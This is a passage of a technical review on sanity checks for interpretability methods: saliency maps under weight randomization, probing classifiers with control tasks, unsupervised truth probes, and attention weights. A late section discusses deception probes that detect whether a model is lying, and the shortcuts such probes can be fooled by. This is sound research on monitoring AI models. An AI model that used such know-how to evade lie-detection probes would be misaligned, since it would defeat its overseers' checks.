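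Proposed repairs to LRP helped only partly. One repair uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. With this change, the maps for VGG-16 did change after randomization, but mostly in how whole regions were scaled. The maps for ResNet-50 still converged.

Explanations that treat the backward pass as a plain product of matrices do not apply to Guided Backpropagation, because it applies an extra ReLU. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives one argument for both Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. Both methods filter out terms that would pull the result away from the layer's activations. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any rule of this kind approximately returns the input image. This extends Nie and colleagues' result to more methods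 and to a wider class of random weights.

Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind the 2018 tests. The bug kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical while the early layers were randomized. The NIPS reviewer who questioned the implementation was right, and the claim that these maps never change was too strong. After the correction, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change when only the last layer was randomized.

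### What a faithful map should keep

Binder, Weber and colleagues make the most developed objection to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept it as a pass-or-fail test but not as a way to rank methods. Much of their argument concerns the lower layers, which stay trained for most of the test.

They write the partly randomized network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. In their VGG-16 example, lake water, grass and skin stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps after they randomized the layers above the twelfth.

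Strongly active units also tend to stay important when the weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues calculated the chance that a weakly active group of units outweighs a strongly active one under random weights. Their formula gives at most about 3% for two groups of equal size feeding one neuron, if activations are at least ten times larger in the strong group. So the parts of the image that activate the lower layers most strongly will usually dominate the output of a random classifier too.

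Skip connections preserve even more. When the team randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so it was appropriate that the LRP map hardly changed.

The measurement has a separate fault. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an unearned advantage over smoother methods.

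Binder and colleagues then compared the randomization test's ranking with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

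The occlusion results don't clearly outweigh the randomization results. A map that traces the prominent parts of an image will do well under occlusion, because blurring those parts hurts almost any classifier. Zheng and colleagues explain both results by the maps' resemblance to the input, which helps them do well under occlusion and means they barely change when the weights are randomized. Occlusion also gives the network unnatural images. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter version of the test that retrains the network after removing the pixels. In that version, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were equally bad and did worse than a random baseline.

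The argument about intact lower layers justifies some similarity between the maps, but it doesn't defend the z⁺ rule, because the experiment with a randomly chosen class left the whole network intact. If the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are almost identical, a user can't tell from them why the network scored one class higher than the other.

### Confounding by the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in the image. If a random network preserves the input reasonably well, its map may highlight the digit, as the correct map for the trained network does. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound.

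They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher tests it on, so a comparison on one task mixes the two influences. Their remedy is to average the difference between the trained and the random map over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x).

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, and M′ a random one. The formula matters only if some tasks force the trained network to look somewhere a random one would not, so they built such tasks:

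- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. It reached about 77%.

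Guided Backpropagation passed in each case. Its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for random ones, and in the combined images they highlighted the object that determined the label. The plain gradient also passed the two combined-image tasks.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the trained convolutional filters affect which patches appear in the map, since a network trained to find circles may well learn different filters from one trained to read digits. But the evidence consists of example pictures that only compare different networks. Yona and Greenfeld did not check whether the maps distinguish two classes within one network, which the method had done badly. They concluded that a careful version of the test may be too weak to justify preferring one method over another.

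### Multipliers, signs and initialization

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran the randomization test on Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, the version without the multiplication had roughly half the SSIM of the full version after randomization, and its maps looked random from the third randomized block onwards. The structure that survived in the full version came largely from the image.

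The result was different for text, so failing on photographs doesn't imply failing on text. With BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions produced explanations that stopped resembling the original ones as soon as the top layer was random. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel, so the input leaves no visible pattern in the explanation.

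The paper is weaker evidence on whether the choice of random weights matters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues noted that the way they drew the weights could make the network's output less smooth and so distort infidelity, another quality score. Infidelity rose from about 3 to over 12 million at one stage. But they used only one scheme for drawing weights in the image experiments, and did not show that another would change which methods pass. Guided Backpropagation still failed in their experiments.

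### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the tests' known faults. Their smooth test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them. This should cancel most of the noise that made gradient methods look good.

Their efficient test avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is

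(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained),

with every layer of the random network re-initialized. A map with an entropy of 3 for the trained network and 3.6 for the random one would score 0.2. A positive score means that the map became more complex once the network had lost what it learned.

Averaging out the noise raised SSIM most for gradient methods and barely changed it for Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺ rule. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise in the maps did bias the comparison but explained only a small part of the difference.

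The efficient test changed the rankings much more and placed Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on every dataset and network. As a control, the team included purely random maps, which should rank last. The random maps ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins.

A rise in complexity is also a rather indirect sign of faithfulness. In Nie and colleagues' pictures, Guided Backpropagation kept more of the background for a random network than for a trained one. That difference alone might raise the entropy, even if the map contained nothing about the network's choice of class.

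Hedström and colleagues also randomized the layers in reverse order, starting with the one nearest the pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomized in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomization went from the bottom up. Even the maps of Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule changed faster, though they had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization. Hedström and colleagues consider the bottom-up order a better test because it disrupts the whole forward pass. It is also easier for these two methods to pass, since their known weakness is that their maps hardly depend on the later layers.

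The team compared the tests by measuring how stable each one's results were under small disturbances and how much they changed under large ones. One of the repaired tests scored highest in all 16 settings, though often narrowly, and no test scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is ideal.

### A method built to pass

If noise can pass the test, researchers can also design a method to pass it. Gupta and Arora did this openly in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They compute a gradient-times-input map for every class and compare the maps pixel by pixel. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero.

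In a random network, every class is equally likely to win a pixel, so Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k for k classes, or 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On VGG-19, the map went almost blank once any one layer was randomized, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. In a well-trained network, the chosen class often scores two to four times as high as the others, so it wins enough pixels to leave a recognizable map. Applying the same competition to LRP's maps also removed much of the bird after randomization.

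The rationale for the filter is sensible, since a pixel that supports another class more strongly is poor evidence for the chosen one. But the competition rule itself produces the blank map, so passing the test adds little evidence that the map is right for a trained network. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a blank map may even be wrong when only the last layer is random. Such a network still computes its output from trained features, and a faithful map should show which ones.

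### Object detectors

Object detectors find and label several things in one picture, which avoids some of the problems with MNIST. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. For 15 detections, they judged by eye how much the maps changed after randomization and gave higher scores for larger changes.

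| Detector | Guided Backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated Gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation's special rule for them never applies, and the method reduces to the plain gradient, which accounts for its good score there. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern appeared in the maps after randomization and kept the SSIM high.

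The criterion for passing is also unclear. The paper's discussion states that every method passes the weight test, but its conclusion states that only EfficientDet-D0 passes and that the SSD maps are insensitive to random weights. The same maps can evidently support either verdict when no threshold is set in advance.

### Which verdicts survive

The plain gradient has been sensitive to the weights in every version of the test. In some versions it also scored better than smoother methods, but part of that advantage came from noise, and the smoother methods scored better in the efficient version.

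The evidence supports a narrower verdict on Guided Backpropagation than the one from 2018. Randomization from the top, the comparison of classes and Nie and colleagues' mathematics all indicate that its maps hardly depend on the later layers or on the class in ordinary ReLU classifiers. The broader claim that its maps are independent of the model is false, because they change when the early layers are randomized and can show which object a network learned to detect. The method might help check which image features a network detects, but it is a poor guide to why the network predicted one class over another. The same restriction applies to LRP under the z⁺ rule, while basic LRP should be judged together with gradient times input.

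Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fail the saliency tests on photographs when researchers compare absolute values. Both do much better when researchers keep the signs, leave out the multiplication by the input, or use text instead of photographs.

Rankings are the least reliable result, since they change with the similarity measure, the noise and the network. Researchers still use the original procedure to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a network from the top and found a low absolute rank correlation between the maps. It took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although maps of pure noise would also have given a low correlation.

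## Probing classifiers on random encoders and control tasks

Saliency methods apply fixed rules to a network, but a probe is a classifier that researchers train, so it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers have checked probes by running them on networks with random weights and by training them on random labels. These two controls test different things, so a probe can pass one and fail the other.

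### What a probe's accuracy is supposed to mean

To train a probe, researchers choose a property, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, and collect sentences labelled for it. They run each sentence through the network, keeping its weights frozen, and record the activations at one layer. The probe learns to predict the label from these activations alone, and researchers then measure its accuracy on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, so it can find more complicated patterns.

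In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. They stated the usual inference that if a probe for tense succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information" in those numbers. Many researchers went further and concluded that the network had learned the probed property in training, or that it relies on the property to do its job. Probe accuracy alone doesn't support either conclusion.

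### Untrained encoders

Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each and tested a range of encoders, including some with random weights. For six of the tasks, the table compares an untrained recurrent encoder with the same encoder after training on English–French translation. It also includes a baseline that averages the sentence's word vectors and ignores their order.

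| Task (accuracy in %) | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Whether an odd word has replaced the original | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

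For tense, training the encoder added 0.3 points. The untrained encoder benefited from input word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, and averaging those vectors was enough to reach 89.1%. Conneau and colleagues ensured that no main verb appeared in both the training and test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, most of the verbs had the same tense as the main verb, so a classifier could infer the answer from the other verbs.

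The odd-word result is harder to explain, because the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one even though averaged word vectors scored close to chance. Conneau and colleagues suspected that something in the architecture was responsible but could not say what. The architecture matters, because an untrained convolutional encoder did much worse. It scored 47.5% on phrase structure, against 77.6% after training on translation.

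Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also randomized the word vectors, so that pretrained vectors could not help the probes. They trained MLP probes to tag words by part of speech, varying the number of labelled sentences. As a baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained network | Best trained network |
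|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. With 1% of the labels, it fell 20 points behind and did worse than the simple baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples memorizes word combinations and their tags. This would work on a random network, since different words still produce different activations.

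They tested the idea by training probes to identify neighbouring words from the activations. The untrained networks beat all the trained ones at this. Training had apparently made the exact words harder to recover and the grammar easier to recover, a change that barely shows in tagging accuracy when the probes are trained on plenty of labels.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang assign random tags to words to measure how well a probe can memorize. Each word keeps the same tag wherever it appears, so a probe that memorizes perfectly will correctly tag every word that appeared in training and can only guess the tags of other words.

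Hewitt and Liang built a second control for grammatical structure. In the real task, the probe must find each word's parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules for its parent: always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last.

The probes took the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, as input and were trained on about 40,000 sentences. The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For the parent task, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, replaced the linear one. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, apart from small rounding differences.

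| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Tags: selectivity | Parents: real | Parents: control | Parents: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP with two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
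| MLP with one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP with two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The linear probe and the MLP with one hidden layer differ by 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 21 on random tags. The MLP's 97.3% on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score, because the MLP also reaches 92.8% on random tags and could have learned much of the real tagging the same way. On the parent task, the same MLP scored slightly higher on the arbitrary rules than on the grammar.

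The tuned probes use settings that Hewitt and Liang chose for high selectivity. For tagging, they cut the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. A well-chosen penalty on large weights also raised selectivity, as did using fewer training sentences for tagging. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective.

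Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With MLP probes, tagging accuracy was 97.1% for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors and 97.0% for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives no sign that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. Its selectivity was higher, at 8.8 against 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the second layer have less access to the identity of the words and must be using something ELMo learned. This is plausible, though the gap in selectivity directly shows only that words are harder to memorize from the second layer.

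High selectivity does not show that the network learned the property during training, either. With a linear probe, the untrained network had 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, which most researchers would consider a good result. High selectivity may indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", as Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 review, but an untrained network can encode it too. A claim about learning therefore also needs a comparison with random weights.

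### Properties the network did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used a control in which the probed property cannot help the network with its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Tense cannot help the network here because it is the same in every example. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large random sample in which tense varied.

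Probes recovered tense about equally well when it was useless and when it varied. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8% in the first case and 82.9% in the second. The largest gap among the four architectures was two percentage points. The probes' training and test sentences shared no main verbs, so memorizing those verbs cannot explain the result.

Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, accuracy for the same architecture fell from 82.5% to 61.4% (chance is 50%). Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

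They also built an artificial task in which the network had to check whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Larger networks kept more of this information, while making the probe larger did not consistently raise its accuracy.

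A probe can predict a property more accurately from a trained network than from a random one even if the trained network doesn't use that property. To show that the network uses tense, for example, researchers would have to change the tense information in its activations and see whether its answers change. Ravichander and colleagues think a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a network is unlikely to rely on something that a good probe cannot find.

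### The argument for stronger probes

Hewitt and Liang's results suggest using weak probes, which have less room to memorize. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

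H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. No probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) can be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that error is a lower bound on the information R contains about the tag. In English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had an error of 0.23, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Deliberately using a weaker probe only makes the estimate worse, since an error of 0.50 would have given a bound of 3.11.

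They also object to treating memorization as cheating, because knowing a language includes remembering which words are nouns. A lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training is an ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorize badly.

The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another experiment in the paper had ranked it as the most selective. The proposed explanation is that representations encode word identity, so success on a control task is not due to the probe alone.

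Pimentel and colleagues' definition has its own problem. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. Its activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and so do those of a random network that keeps sentences distinct. Mutual information cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one, or from the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues draw the first part of this conclusion themselves and suggest that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't define ease of extraction.

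Their experiments also give little support to large claims about BERT. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was at most 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. It provided more information about grammatical relations in all eleven, by up to 12.2%. Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. With limited data, even their strongest probes were partly measuring ease of learning.

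### Counting the bits

*Pareto Probing* (2020) treats a probe's accuracy and simplicity as a trade-off, because researchers can game either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two in one measure, the number of bits a sender who knows the labels would need to transmit them all to a receiver who has only the activations.

Their simpler version, the online code, works in steps:

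1. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. A correct label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so a label at 0.5 costs one bit and a label at 0.9 costs about 0.15.
4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

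If tᵢ is the number of labels sent after block i, the total for S blocks is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), with i from 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A property that is easy to learn from a few examples gives a short code. A probe that has to memorize every word separately pays for many poor predictions first. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's own weights and gives similar results.

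Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the default two-layer MLP.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real | Kilobits: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

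Code length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. For parts of speech at the first layer, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The code for word vectors alone was 462 kilobits, so even random layers made the tags easier to learn by mixing in context. Code length can still miss an effect of training, though. On coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for the trained network's (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits).

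Description length is a workable way to define "easy to extract". It still needs a control, because a code of 192 kilobits is hard to interpret without knowing that a random network needs 294. Like accuracy, it cannot show that the network uses the property.

### BERT and 20 random copies

Voita and Titov's tables give only one random result per layer, so they don't show how much results vary between random networks. Méloux and colleagues compared each layer of BERT with the same layer in 20 random re-initializations. To test for sentiment, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe to classify the sentences as positive or negative.

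Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. Their advantage over probes on the random copies grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer. A random BERT probably does well because the averaged activations still depend on which words are in the review, and a word like "awful" is a strong clue to its sentiment.

For parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues used 500 sentences and found that only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random copies, which kept the trained embeddings. However, the figures for this experiment are unreliable, because the researchers report an R² (the share of variation explained)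 of about 0.12 for the embeddings and about 0.38 after the random layers, but call the change a decrease.

The paper describes no correction for testing BERT's twelve layers, and with only 20 random copies, no layer could have stayed significant after dividing the threshold by twelve. If BERT were no different from its random copies and the layers were independent, at least one layer would appear significant 44% of the time without a correction. The layers are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result for the middle layers, because earlier studies had found the best tagging accuracy there too. A cleaner test would compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random copy, which gives one p-value and needs no correction.

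The negative result for sentiment is weak evidence for a different reason. With 20 random copies, a layer is significant only if it beats all of them. A layer that would beat 98% of random networks has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of doing so, which means the test misses it a third of the time. With 99 copies, up to four can do at least as well as the trained network, and the chance of detecting the same layer rises to about 95%. So although the experiment shows that guessing was far too easy a baseline, BERT's training may still have added information about sentiment.

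### Searching for truth without labels

The same questions matter more when the property is truth. A supervised truth probe needs people to label statements as true or false, so it may learn what people believe, and it is hard to train on questions that people cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two statements have opposite values.

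Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the probe assigns to the "yes" and "no" versions being true. CCS minimizes the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25. Before training, CCS also removes the average difference between "yes" and "no" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect the answer word.

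The natural control for CCS is a random direction that hasn't been fitted to any data. In the blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger reported that random linear probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. CCS did better, but not by much, so much of its accuracy on those datasets came from the contrast pairs and not from the search for consistency. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the pairs differ most, recovers nearly all of CCS's performance.

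*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency condition does not single out truth. A probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether the question mentions a company. If the question has the feature, the probe outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version. Otherwise, it outputs the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero whatever the right answer is.

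A real CCS probe is linear and cannot represent every such rule, so they also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review stating that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes tended to track Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. According to a co-author's talk, about half of the probes learned her view instead of the truth. The team concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

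This is a more serious problem than the one that random encoders revealed. The trained model does represent Alice's opinion, so the probe would differ from one on a random network and could pass a randomization test, even though it had found Alice's opinion rather than the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group to reduce the problem. This removes some prominent but irrelevant features, but it cannot separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

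*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. It studies models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and finds that probes trained on contexts where the model answers truthfully can still recover the right answer where it does not. The researchers could check the probes because they had built in the errors and knew the right answers. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

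### Controls for deception probes

A deception probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model is lying. Its training examples may differ in much more than honesty. If the deceptive examples come from prompts that tell the model to lie, the probe can score well by detecting those prompts. A control task with random word tags would not reveal this, because the shortcut does not depend on memorizing words.

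*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better model for such a control, though it does not concern deception. It trains probes on internal states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict which states will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

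The paper therefore uses two sets of control labels. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. Selectivity here is a probe's AUROC on the real labels minus its AUROC on the control labels, where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, averaging 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

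A control test for a deception probe would use prompts in place of positions. Researchers would collect honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts and shuffle the labels within each prompt. A probe that only recognizes prompts would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, while one that detects something about the answer would do better on the real labels. Even then, it might be detecting hesitant wording or the opinion of a character like Alice rather than deception. A classifier given only the text would help test for the first possibility, and scenarios in which the character's opinion differs from the truth would help test for the second.

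## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights, unlike probes, are part of the network's own computation, so many researchers took them as a direct record of which words mattered to a prediction. In 2019, two teams tested this interpretation and found it unreliable. A third team replied that one of the tests had been unfair.

### How attention combines words

In the models that these teams studied, an encoder first turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, its hidden state hₜ. An attention layer computes a score sₜ for each hidden state and converts the scores into weights:

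αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and sums the results, and the prediction depends on the text only through this sum. If a model classifies a film review as negative and gives "waste" by far the highest weight, it is natural to conclude that "waste" was the reason.

Attention weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state can contain information about many words. Most of the encoders in this debate were recurrent networks, such as BiLSTMs, which read the text in both directions and carry information from word to word. The hidden state for "was" may therefore reflect that "waste" appears later in a review.

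In a made-up example with three words, each hidden state provides some evidence for or against a positive review, and the model converts the weighted average of this evidence into a probability.

| Encoder | Evidence at "waste", "was", "movie" | Probability with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Probability with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes the words | −4.8, −4.5, −4.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Keeps the words separate | −6, 0, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

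If the encoder has spread the bad news over all three hidden states, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight.

### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with attention on seven text classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

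They compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with a leave-one-out measure, which is the change in the output after deleting a word. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the different predicted classes.

| Task | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: leave-one-out | No mixing of words: gradient |
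|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. The much higher values in the last column come from models whose hidden states each depend on only one word, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information across words.

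Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a text's many irrelevant words might lower τ. They replied that gradients and leave-one-out scores face the same noise, yet on most tasks these two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. A later study, described in the review *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), weakens this argument. It found that five established explanation methods and attention all agreed with one another only slightly, so attention's disagreement with another method is poor evidence against it.

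Jain and Wallace next kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally received much of the weight. For one negative film review, which the model had scored at 0.01, the median change was 0.006.

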